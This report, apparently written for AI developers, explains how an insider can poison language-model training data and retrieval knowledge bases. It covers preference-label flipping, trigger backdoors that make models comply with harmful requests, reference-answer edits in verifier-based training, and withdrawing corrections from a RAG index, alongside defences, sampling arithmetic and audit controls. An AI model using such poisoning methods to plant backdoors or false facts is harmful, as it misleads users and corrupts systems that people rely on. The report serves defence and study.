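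*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In one test, the researchers rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of comparisons to mention a company or a political subject. When the trigger was present, mentions rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and 81.9 in the least resistant. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others, so a larger model is not reliably safer.

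Their other test is closer to what a labeller can do. They swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of comparisons, though they also added a trigger to the prompts. A separate reward model then scored the results. Depending on the model, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, truthfulness by 2 to 20 and honesty by less than 12. The smaller drops in truthfulness and honesty are mildly reassuring about false facts, although we can learn little about any single fact from an overall score.

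### Can ratings teach a false fact?

The most direct test is *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a chatbot user who chooses prompts and rates the answers but can't write them. The user tried to teach the model about an animal that doesn't exist, and supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples.

In a test with two options, the rate at which the model chose the false description rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts the user had written. Guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result may mean only that the model had become unsure. When asked open questions, the model gave its original answer, even in tests with up to 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, it made the false claim in 16% of its answers.

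The results were very different when the researchers wrote the false answers directly into the training data. With the same number of examples, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of its answers to open-ended questions.

This is the best evidence that correcting answers gives a person far more control than rating them. A labeller who rewrites poor answers can put a wrong date into the text herself. The developer should therefore keep the original answer beside the correction and have a second person check any changed facts.

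Most of these tests used a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the model was trained with DPO instead, it chose the false option in 11% of two-option questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but 11% is well below that result's 51%. Their user also had more freedom than a labeller with assigned work, because she picked the prompts. A developer that trains on users' ratings can limit this kind of manipulation by filtering out prompts that tell the model what to answer and by capping how many ratings it accepts from each user.

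The ratings for insecure code had a larger effect. After similar training, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to write than to replace what it knows with a new claim.

It is unclear whether adding honest ratings weakens the effect of false ones. Rando and Tramèr thought the share of false comparisons mattered more than their number, because the attack worked less well after training twice on data with 3% false comparisons than after training once on data with 5%. But repeating examples is different from adding new ones. Hillel and colleagues varied the number of honest examples directly and found that the number of false ones mattered most. With 100 false examples among 10,000 honest ones, their model chose false financial news 73% of the time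 in the two-option test, up from 34% before training.

This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors in pretraining. Developers shouldn't assume that ratings on cookery or poetry will protect a fact about a treaty. A cap on each topic helps because it counts only the ratings relevant to that fact.

### Two datasets together

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how poisoning both the example answers and the preference data affects four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

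They first altered 90 of the 4,500 example refusals (2%) so that the model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. More than 90% of such requests then succeeded. Preference training on clean data reduced that figure to nearly zero, so the backdoor appeared to be gone.

False preference labels alone gave mixed results. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO complied with every triggered request once 2% of the labels were false, but with a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, even 5% false labels had no meaningful effect. When both datasets were poisoned, the backdoor worked at levels that had failed when only one was poisoned.

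The PPO result seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's, because their backdoor did appear at 5%. Their assistant had also trained on poisoned example answers before the preference stage, which may explain part of the difference, although they say the attack works without this. The two teams also used different models, so developers can't rely on 5% as a threshold.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that testing one dataset at a time underestimates the risk. An audit that checks the example answers and the ratings separately could miss a problem that appears only when a model trains on both. A developer should also test the finished assistant, and avoid giving one person or supplier control of both datasets.

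A model can also learn to rank an answer highly without learning to write it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two models on data in which 10% of the comparisons were false. The models learned to rate the attacker's answers above the honest ones, but this only partly changed what they wrote. A developer that tests only how a model ranks answers could overestimate the damage, and should also test what it writes.

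### What the theory adds

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to give a model a chosen behaviour. For DPO, their lower limit is roughly:

comparisons needed ≥ c × d² − N

Here d is the distance between the starting model's parameters and those of the model the attacker wants, N is the number of honest comparisons, and c depends on the training settings. Doubling d quadruples the first term.

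*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) takes this work to mean that an attacker may need to add many comparisons. That is reasonable when d is large. But the formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons, so with a large enough dataset the lower limit falls below zero and doesn't rule out even a small attack. The formula therefore can't show that collecting more ratings makes a model safe.

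The theory also suggests that DPO resists large changes better than training with a reward model does, but in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments DPO was the more vulnerable of the two. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the theory uses a simplified model and doesn't involve a trigger. It also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training and can write any pair of answers, which is far more knowledge and control than a labeller has.

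*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies an attacker who can only reverse existing labels, which is closer to a labeller's position. It presents a method for finding a smaller set of reversed labels that would produce the same reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier study in which reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model.

Choosing labels this way requires seeing the whole dataset. An engineer who can open the ratings file can do that, but a labeller sees only the items assigned to her. The developer should limit who can read the full file, and compare the ratings used for training with those the labellers submitted.

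Some researchers are trying to make training more tolerant of false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversals, including deliberate ones. A cap on each rater's share of the labels would help a developer estimate how many reversals the training must withstand, because it limits how many labels one person could reverse. An older version of DPO designed for noisy labels gives some reason for caution, because it helped only slightly when Fu and colleagues tested it. The average damage was 28.6 points, against 30.0 with ordinary DPO and 22.7 with another method, IPO.

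### What a reviewer can change

A reviewer can approve bad work, reject good work or, in some projects, edit the reference answers that software uses to score a model. None of the experiments above tests a reviewer's decisions, but the same arithmetic gives an idea of their effect.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 honest ratings favour 1494 and 200 favour 1499. A reviewer rejects 400 of the correct ratings as careless, without altering any. Only 67% of the remaining ratings then favour 1494, and the difference in scores falls from 1.39 to 0.69. A labeller would have to reverse about 22% of the original ratings, chosen at random, to have the same effect.

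A cap on each rater's share of the work doesn't prevent this, because one reviewer may handle every rater's work. The developer can also cap each reviewer's share and assign reviews at random. It should keep the rejected ratings too, so that it can count them. In this example, a simple count would show that the reviewer rejected half of the ratings for 1494 and none of those for 1499.

Approving bad work is harder to notice than rejecting good work, because a labeller may complain about a rejection but nobody has a reason to complain about an approval. The sample a second reviewer checks should therefore include approved work, and the second reviewer shouldn't see the first decision before making her own.

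Reference answers matter most in the newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. Sanderson and colleagues did not test this method because it is robust to poisoned preference data, but it still depends on whoever supplies the tasks and the correct answers. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding poisoned tasks without changing the checking program. An ordinary labeller couldn't do this, because it requires control over the training prompts.

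In the method Guo and colleagues describe, the program marks each of the model's attempts at a task 1 or 0. The training software subtracts the task's average mark from each mark and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the marks are. Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose the model answers the treaty question eight times, giving 1494 six times and 1499 twice. If the reference answer is correctly set to 1494, each 1494 answer gets +0.58 and each 1499 answer gets −1.73. If a reviewer changes the reference answer to 1499, each 1494 answer gets −0.58 and each 1499 answer gets +1.73. That edit reverses the direction of training on the question, whereas a single false rating shifts an average slightly.

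If all eight attempts give 1494, they all score 0, and the task has no effect because no attempt did better than the others. So this too works only if the model sometimes gives the wrong answer by itself.

A developer can also use the attempts to find the edit, by listing the tasks on which most attempts give the same answer but the reference answer is different, and having someone other than the reviewer look up the correct one. Some of these will be hard questions on which the model keeps making the same mistake, so a mismatch alone doesn't justify changing a reference answer. Requiring a source and a second person's approval for every edit would stop many false answers before training begins.

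## What can a person who curates a retrieval knowledge base change?

A curator can change a system's answers without modifying the model, and sometimes without writing anything false. Adding one false passage is often enough to make a simple RAG system answer incorrectly, although systems that can search more than once are more resistant. Removing a correction can do as much damage and is harder to notice. Researchers have mostly studied added text, so there is less evidence about removal.

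### Where a curator has influence

When an organisation adds a document to a knowledge base, software splits it into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software also turns each user's question into an embedding and gives the model the few passages whose embeddings are most similar. A curator can change which passages the model receives, and what they say, by admitting, editing or removing documents. In many systems, the curator also decides which sources take priority and which users can see each document.

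A passage can closely match a question and still be wrong or out of date. The databases that store embeddings often hold little information about how far to trust each passage, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). A system can also mix up different editions of one document. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a standard system was asked about version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool. It retrieved text from three versions, with conflicting information about whether a function was still supported.

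A curator could cause a false answer by marking an old edition as current. Checking the document's origin wouldn't help, because the document is genuine. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes this problem in the stored memory of AI agents, where an organisation's own cancelled policy passes every provenance check. Retrieval software should check a document's status as well as its origin, and drop withdrawn documents before they reach the model.

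A curator can make the system give outdated answers without editing or deleting anything, by changing access settings. If the curator restricts the correct edition of a document to managers, everyone else gets answers from the old one. Developers should log changes to priority and access settings just as they log edits, and test the system from an ordinary user's account.

### When a correction disappears

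Suppose a museum printed an exhibition guide that dated the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1499. Staff copied the year into a wall label, a teachers' pack, a press release and an audio script. Someone later spotted the mistake and added a notice to the knowledge base giving the correct year, 1494.

The museum's chatbot retrieves five passages for each question. While the notice is in the knowledge base, the model receives it along with four of the old documents, so its input includes evidence for 1494. If a curator withdraws the notice, the fifth old document takes its place, and all five passages give 1499.

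The curator has added no false text. The five documents are unaltered, so their hashes match. The chatbot cites them accurately, and the answer gets the highest score on a check that counts how many sources agree. To catch the change, someone has to notice that a document is missing.

Removing everything about the treaty would probably do less harm, because a model can often answer a well-known question from its training. It can't do that for a fact found only in the organisation's own files, such as a storeroom code or a local safety rule. Ideally it would then decline to answer, but *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models decline less often once they have retrieved text, and that they often answer wrongly when the text isn't sufficient.

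Developers can instruct a model to decline to answer when the evidence is poor. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises a study of small models in which this instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The museum's five passages are misleading evidence, so the instruction would probably not help there.

### Five texts among millions

The best-known study of false text in a knowledge base is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025). The researchers chose 100 questions for each of three collections, which held about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they picked a false answer and added five texts that supported it. The system gave the false answer 74% to 99% of the time, depending on the collection, the model and how much the attacker knew about the search software. Results were similar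 with 21 million passages from Wikipedia.

The size of the collection gave little protection because the model received only five texts per question. Five false texts were about 0.0002% of the smallest collection but nearly everything the model received. They also displaced the correct texts, so the model rarely received conflicting sources. When the researchers retrieved 50 texts instead, only about a tenth were false, and the attack's success rate on one collection fell sharply, to 41–43%. However, the model then had to process ten times as many texts.

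Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker chose the questions in advance. On 1,000 other questions, the added texts changed 0% or 0.4% of the answers, depending on the version of the attack. The attack would therefore have little effect on most users, but a broad test of the system's accuracy would probably miss it.

The researchers give an insider as an example of someone who could add such texts to a company's private collection. Unlike their simulated attacker, a curator can read the collection, and she may also be able to remove documents that contradict the texts she adds.

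They also tested defences. Removing duplicates had no effect, and when users' questions were reworded before the search, attacks still succeeded at least 79% of the time. A check for unnatural writing could not catch most of the false texts without also flagging many legitimate ones. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that defences that examine only the text depend on something the attacker controls. A developer can avoid this weakness by also checking who added a document and who approved it.

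### How newer models cope

*PoisonedRAG* tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five newer ones on 700 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. Its collection had 182,546 short articles, including 12 altered versions of each correct article, and each model received up to five articles per question. The last column of the table averages results across three kinds of factual error, from subtle to obvious.

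| Model | No articles | Only correct articles | Correct and altered articles mixed | Only articles with a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 27.2% |

*Share of questions answered correctly.*

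Every model did worse with only false articles than with none. Greater prior knowledge didn't protect a model either, since Qwen3 scored higher than Opus 4.6 without articles but was misled far more often by false ones. Opus 4.6 still answered correctly about three-quarters of the time with only false articles, so a capable model can often reject them.

The models recovered much of their accuracy when correct articles were also available, even though about 79% of the retrieved passages came from altered versions. This supports guarding against deletions, since a correct document can limit the damage from several bad ones. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because half of the altered versions contained only wrong figures or irrelevant filler, which rarely changed the answer.

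An insider could also do harm by changing a search filter. Yang and colleagues used the same collection throughout their experiment and changed only a filter that decided which articles the search could return. With Qwen3, changing the filter moved the result between 100% and about 30%. An ordinary knowledge base won't contain a false copy of every page, but it may well contain old drafts and superseded editions that a changed filter could let through, so changes to search filters need a second person's approval.

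In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) added just one false document for each of 921 questions for which the search already found a correct passage. He tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in four kinds of system. The plain system reads ten passages once. The agentic system can search again and look for confirmation. The recursive system writes code to sort through about 2,600 passages. In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue about the answer.

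| System | Correct with no false document | Gave the false answer: plainly written passage | Gave the false answer: passage designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 18.7% | 27.0% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 34.2% | 51.9% |

The plainly written passage is closer to what a careless curator might add. The plain system retrieved it for only about 61.5% of questions, which partly explains the lower figures. When it retrieved the passage and would otherwise have answered correctly, it gave the false answer 49.3% of the time. The agentic system did so only 14.9% of the time, so letting a model search again seems worth the extra computing. The recursive system also did well, but Korn can't tell whether this was because it reasoned better or because one false document has little influence among 2,600.

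When a system rejected the false passage, it usually didn't tell the user about the conflict. With the passage designed to mislead, an automated judge counted 7.5% to 21.6% of responses as giving both a correct answer and an explicit warning, and Korn estimates that the true rates are about half that. A developer can have the system record every conflict it finds and send the disputed passages to someone other than the curator who added them.

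*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. According to Korn, it found that false texts also worked against more advanced versions of RAG, but that systems using Claude were much more resistant. In *RAGStress*, however, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only about half the time when given only false articles. Developers should therefore be cautious about relying on a brand, and should test the exact model they use with their own documents.

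### How this differs from corrupting training data

An edit to a knowledge base takes effect at once, as the changes to Grok's instructions did, so any check has to come before the edit goes live. A developer has more time to find a false training example, because it has no effect until the next training run. A false edit affects only questions that retrieve the edited document, but every user who asks one of them can get the false answer until someone corrects the document.

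An investigator can also usually trace the answer. If the system logs the passages behind each reply, she can find the one that gave 1499, then run the question again without it to check whether the model had made the mistake on its own. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) automates this kind of search, starting from wrong answers that users report or monitoring detects. The logs also show who else received the passage. If 60 people asked about a drug while the wrong dose was online, the hospital could contact each of them.

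Tracing works less well for omissions, because an answer can't cite a document that the system never retrieved. The investigator has to compare the passages retrieved for today's answer with those retrieved for an older answer to the same question. Developers therefore need to keep retrieval logs long enough to make this comparison. They also need to limit who can read the logs, because the logs contain users' questions.

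Restoring one document is quick, but finding every copy of a false statement can be difficult. *MemCut* (2026) studied software that deleted facts from the long-term memory of AI agents by searching for each fact and deleting what it found. Copies that were hard to find survived. In one system, the normal search missed 5–9% of the recoverable information before the clean-up and 39–82% of what was still recoverable afterwards, depending on the method. A clean-up by search can therefore look more complete than it is. Restoring earlier versions from a record of edits is safer, because it doesn't depend on the search finding every copy.

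Deleting the file may not be enough either. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) examines whether a record can still affect which other passages the database returns after the database has confirmed its deletion. After a serious incident, a developer can rebuild the search index from approved files and check that important questions retrieve the expected passages.

### Answering from separate passages

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, which limits how much any single passage can influence the answer. The model answers the question separately from each passage, or from each small group of passages, and the software then combines the answers.

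In one version, the software counts the keywords in the separate answers and keeps those that appear often enough. For short questions, the threshold is the smaller of 3 and 0.2 × n, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. Suppose six of ten passages give the date as 1494, one gives 1499 and three don't give the date. Then n is 7 and the threshold is 1.4, so the software keeps 1494, which appears six times, and drops 1499, which appears once. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

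When one of ten passages was false, this method cut the attack success rate from a high of at least 90% to 15% or less. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that no single added passage would make the answer wrong. In tests of two models with 7 billion parameters each, this guarantee covered 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–38% of questions with short written answers.

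The drawbacks were usually modest. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. Without an attack, accuracy on short questions mostly changed little, although in one case it fell from 69% to 62%. Quality fell more for longer answers, and one model's score for writing biographies dropped from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version.

Xiang and colleagues' method works only while useful correct passages outnumber false ones, and its guarantee falls to zero when half the passages are false. A correct majority is a reasonable assumption for web search, where an outsider is unlikely to control most of the top results, but a weaker one for a company collection that one curator maintains. In the museum example, every separate answer would be 1499. Developers therefore need to combine the method with controls on who can add and remove documents.

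Simpler checks, which count how many sources agree, have the same limit and can also treat copies as independent evidence. The year in all five of the museum's documents came from one guide, so the documents should count as one source. Developers can record where each document's facts came from and look for agreement with at least one source that the same curator doesn't control.

Defences can also make a system less useful. The debate system in Korn's tests gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even when there was no false document, although he warns that his version differs from the original design. Comparisons of defences should include both the attack success rate and the share of honest questions that the system still answers.

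### Controlling what enters and leaves

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) examines a system that answers questions about building rules. The most effective defence was a list of approved documents with a hash for each. The paper recommends that only authenticated people be able to add documents and that the system log every addition. The software must also check the list before it indexes a document. The system builds a graph of facts from its documents, so facts from an unapproved document could still reach the model after a later filter had removed the document's passages.

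False notices of amendments were a particular problem because the system repeated them in every case tested. It is reasonable for a model to give more weight to a notice that a rule has changed, which is also why the museum's correction could outweigh four older documents. The study recommends checking any announced amendment against the official source before acting on it, and stating in each answer which edition of the rules it uses.

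Most organisations would use the approved list to reject files that aren't on it, but the software can also check for listed files that are missing from the index. The curator shouldn't be able to change the list on her own, or she could remove a document from both the list and the index.

Deletion alerts should warn the document's author or another subject expert as soon as the change is made. They should also cover expired documents and new access restrictions. A large clean-up could produce hundreds of alerts, so the software can prioritize documents recently retrieved for users' questions and those that correct another document.

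A second person should approve edits to pages where a mistake could do serious harm, even if users seldom retrieve them. For example, users may retrieve a hospital's page on treating an overdose only twice a year. Reviewing every edit to a large collection would be slow, but the list of high-impact pages can be short. Suppose a collection has 10,000 pages, 200 of them high-impact, and staff make 300 edits a week (invented figures). If staff edit all pages equally often, the reviewer would see about six edits a week.

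Developers can use version history to undo a bad edit, provided the curator can't erase the history. Restoring the whole collection to an earlier date also removes every correction made since then, so it is usually better to restore only the affected documents. If the developer has to restore everything, it should reapply the later approved changes and check that none is missing.

None of these studies measured how often approvals or deletion alerts catch a dishonest curator. Developers could find out by having someone withdraw harmless test documents without warning and recording how long it takes anyone to notice.

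### Test questions after every update

A developer can run the same set of questions after each update and look for changed answers. Random questions aren't very good at detecting a false document, because few answers on other subjects change. In *PoisonedRAG*, one version of the attack changed up to 0.4% of these answers, and the other changed none of 1,000. At the 0.4% rate, 200 random questions have about a 55% chance of including at least one changed answer (1 − 0.996^200).

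Developers should write at least one question for each high-impact document whose answer depends on that document. The software can then run those questions as soon as someone edits or removes the document. Someone other than the curator should write the questions and keep the expected answers, because a curator who controls both the documents and the tests can change them together.

The test should compare the retrieved passages as well as the answers. Sonnet 4 answered 86.7% of the *RAGStress* questions correctly with no articles at all, so a test that compared only answers would miss many deletions. A list of retrieved passages shows that a document is missing even when the model can still answer correctly. Answers can also vary between runs, so the developer should repeat a question before treating a changed answer as a warning.

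Even after testing, facts that affect people's safety still need to be checked against the source. The building-rules system stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so users couldn't tell from the tone which answers to check. The study recommends that a competent person confirm any figure for escape routes, structural strength or guard rails in the official document.

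## Why can quality checks miss deliberate falsehoods?

Quality checks mostly estimate how often people make mistakes. An otherwise careful labeller who falsifies ten answers about the Treaty of Tordesillas hardly changes that estimate, and may score better than an honest but careless colleague. Each of the five common checks misses some falsehoods that another can catch.

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss | What helps to cover the gap |
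|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | The share of items in which a reviewer finds an error | Rare falsehoods, and plausible ones that the reviewer doesn't look up | Extra review of high-impact topics, using a reference work |
| Gold questions | Accuracy on tasks with known answers | False answers to other tasks; errors in the answer key | Review of ordinary items; a source for every key |
| Several labellers per item | Whether people agree | Mistakes they share; several accounts run by one person | Gold questions with sourced answers; identity checks |
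| Statistics for each labeller | How one account compares with the rest | A few false items among many good ones | Separate statistics for each topic |
| Automated filters | Whether text resembles spam, duplicates or known poison | Well-written false statements | Human review of factual claims and of what the filter discards |

### How many items does a reviewer have to read?

In the earlier synthetic-data example, 0.1% of the examples were false, and a reviewer who read 500 at random had about a 39% chance of seeing one. Her chance rises to 63% with 1,000 examples and to 95% with 3,000 (1 − 0.999^3,000). When falsehoods are rare, dividing 3 by the share of items that are false gives about the number she must read for a 95% chance of seeing one.

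If a reviewer recognises only 30% of the falsehoods she sees, a batch with 0.1% false items is as hard to check as one with 0.03% would be if she recognised them all. She has to read more than three times as many items to have the same chance of catching a falsehood. The last row of the table uses 250 documents, the number used to plant a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

| False items in the batch | Sample needed if she recognises all of them | Sample needed if she recognises 30% |
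|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 250 among 100 million | 1.2 million | 4 million |

*Sample sizes for a 95% chance of finding at least one false item (rounded).*

Reading 1.2 million documents at two minutes each would take one person 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Random review is therefore practical for a batch of example answers but not for a web collection.

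A detection rate of 30 per cent is realistic for difficult material. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they spotted 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors. In a 1998 study, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Reviewers should do better when checking a simple fact, such as a date, against the right reference work, because that is easier than reviewing a scientific paper.

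Having a second person read different items is slightly more efficient than having both people read the same sample. If each reader independently recognises 30% of falsehoods, the two together recognise 51%. They then need a sample of about 5,900 items, or 11,800 readings between them, compared with 10,000 for a single reader. Giving one reader a reference work that raises her recognition rate to 90% would cut the sample to about 3,300.

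A developer can measure its reviewers' recognition rate as in the *BMJ* experiment, by adding known errors to a copy of the batch and counting how many the reviewers report. The developer must not train on this copy.

### Choosing which items to read

Sampling by topic can reduce the number of items to check, but only if the developer has some idea which topics matter most. Suppose a dataset has a million items spread evenly over 200 topics, and somebody has falsified 250 of the 5,000 items on one topic. A random sample of the whole dataset needs about 12,000 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one false item. Within the affected topic, 5% of the items are false, so a sample of 60 gives the same chance.

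If the developer doesn't know which topic is affected, it has to read 60 items from each of the 200 topics, which is 12,000 again. It can read fewer by ranking topics by how much harm a mistake could cause. If mistakes could injure someone in only ten topics, such as drug doses, reading 60 items from each of those, or 600 in total, gives the developer a 95% chance of finding tampering on this scale in any one of them. It can check the other topics more lightly, but shouldn't skip them, because the ranking may be wrong.

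A random sample of 3,000 items from a million has about a 74% chance of including nothing by a labeller who wrote only 100. Sampling by author avoids this problem because reviewers read at least a few items by every author. It also makes sense to read more from new authors and from anyone who has recently moved to a high-impact topic.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a reliable check because someone already knows the answer, but it checks only that one item. Suppose a labeller has 2,000 items, including 100 gold questions spread evenly across topics, and she falsifies all ten of her items about one treaty. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is a gold question. Even if one is, she still gets 99 out of 100, and a manager would reasonably assume the error was accidental.

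A developer can improve these odds by using more gold questions on the topics where errors would do the most harm. If half of the treaty items were gold questions, the chance of catching at least one false answer would be 99.9%. The developer should also investigate every missed gold question on these topics, whatever the labeller's overall score. Gold questions are less useful for ratings of tone or style, which may have no single right answer, so checking those ratings depends more on comparing labellers' answers.

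### What disagreement can reveal

When several people label the same item, honest mistakes alone cause a lot of disagreement. Suppose three labellers choose between two answers, and each is independently right 90% of the time. They will split on 27% of items, so a split vote is weak evidence that anyone mislabelled an item deliberately. The majority will be wrong on 2.8% of items.

If one of the three labellers deliberately picks the false answer, the majority is wrong whenever either of the others makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time. A majority vote therefore still protects most items. The votes also provide evidence of the falsification, because the other two outvote the dishonest labeller on 81% of the items she falsifies but would outvote an honest labeller on only 9%.

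An overall statistic hides this trace. Ten falsified items among 2,000 raise the share on which the others outvote her from 9% to about 9.4%, which nobody would notice. On the treaty items alone, the share rises from 9% to 81%. The developer can see this in data it already has by calculating the share separately for each topic.

Separate figures for each labeller on each topic mean many more comparisons, however, and some honest people will look bad by chance. With 500 labellers and 200 topics, there are 100,000 combinations. If each covers ten items, and the software flags a labeller when the others outvote her on at least four, it will flag nearly 900 combinations in which the labeller was honest. Raising the threshold to eight would almost eliminate these false alarms, but would miss someone who falsified only half of her items. Developers should therefore check the flagged items before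 penalising anyone.

False accusations happen. The exposed Scale AI files included lists with titles such as "Good and Bad Folks" and "move all cheating taskers", and Ticong reports that other documents named contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". Banning honest specialists also leaves fewer people to outvote a dishonest one.

### How often do experts get it wrong?

Benchmarks are a good guide to how common honest mistakes are, because experts write and check them and others later have reason to look for faults. A benchmark problem is much like a gold question, since both have a task and an answer key. Three recent audits found far more errors than the original checks had suggested, and none alleged sabotage.

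FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. At release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, after a full audit, the revised version of June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set.

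SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, was screened more strictly at the start. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to be faulty, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the set would be faulty, even though three experts had approved every problem.

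OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. The two groups' judgements about the type of fault overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that let incomplete solutions pass, while the agents judged that 4.1% did. So careful reviewers with the same evidence can disagree about whether a task is broken and why.

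Curated reference databases have similar problems. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* describes a public database of immunology findings, in which specialists extract data from scientific papers and colleagues check the entries. In a sample of 97 papers, the colleagues found problems in the entries for 72. Of the 192 problems, 102 were curation errors and 74 were omissions. Only 16 were typing errors or duplicates, which software can easily catch. An organisation without a second review would have kept these mistakes.

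AI models have become useful for this kind of checking. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* reports that in early tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 found 7 of 13 errors that researchers had planted in papers, while another study found that it struggled with major faults and focused on typing errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, though people had not finished checking them. A developer can use a model to read far more items than its staff could, as long as people check what it flags and a sample of what it passes.

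### How honest mistakes hide deliberate ones

Honest errors at these rates make it harder to identify tampering by sampling. Suppose that a batch of 100,000 items contains 5,000 honest mistakes, and a dishonest labeller has falsified another 100 items. A reviewer who reads 3,000 items and recognises every error will find about 153, of which about three are deliberate. She has very likely found at least one falsified item, but has no reason to suspect it more than the other errors.

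The developer should correct every error the reviewer finds, whatever the motive. But if it corrects only those errors, about 97 of the 100 deliberate falsehoods will remain in the items she didn't read.

To find the rest, the developer has to look for patterns. Honest mistakes about a treaty's date will usually vary, with one person writing 1493 and another 1594. If one account keeps submitting the same wrong year, a reviewer should read everything it has submitted on the subject. This pattern doesn't prove intent, since the museum staff who copied 1499 from a faulty exhibition guide also repeated one wrong year without trying to deceive anyone. The provenance record can help distinguish the two cases by showing whether the labeller used a faulty source.

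### Who is doing the work?

Statistics for each labeller rely on each account representing one person, and reports on the labelling industry give reason to doubt this. The reports also suggest that some suppliers have struggled to catch even obvious rubbish.

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 *Inc.* magazine story based on internal Scale AI documents and interviews with former contractors. The story concerns a project to train Google's AI systems, which Scale was supposed to staff with experts. Over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and text written by ChatGPT.

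A former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether people had them. The manager also said that Scale once moved 800 spammers into the team, and that there weren't enough people to track them down. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid and that some who were caught came back.

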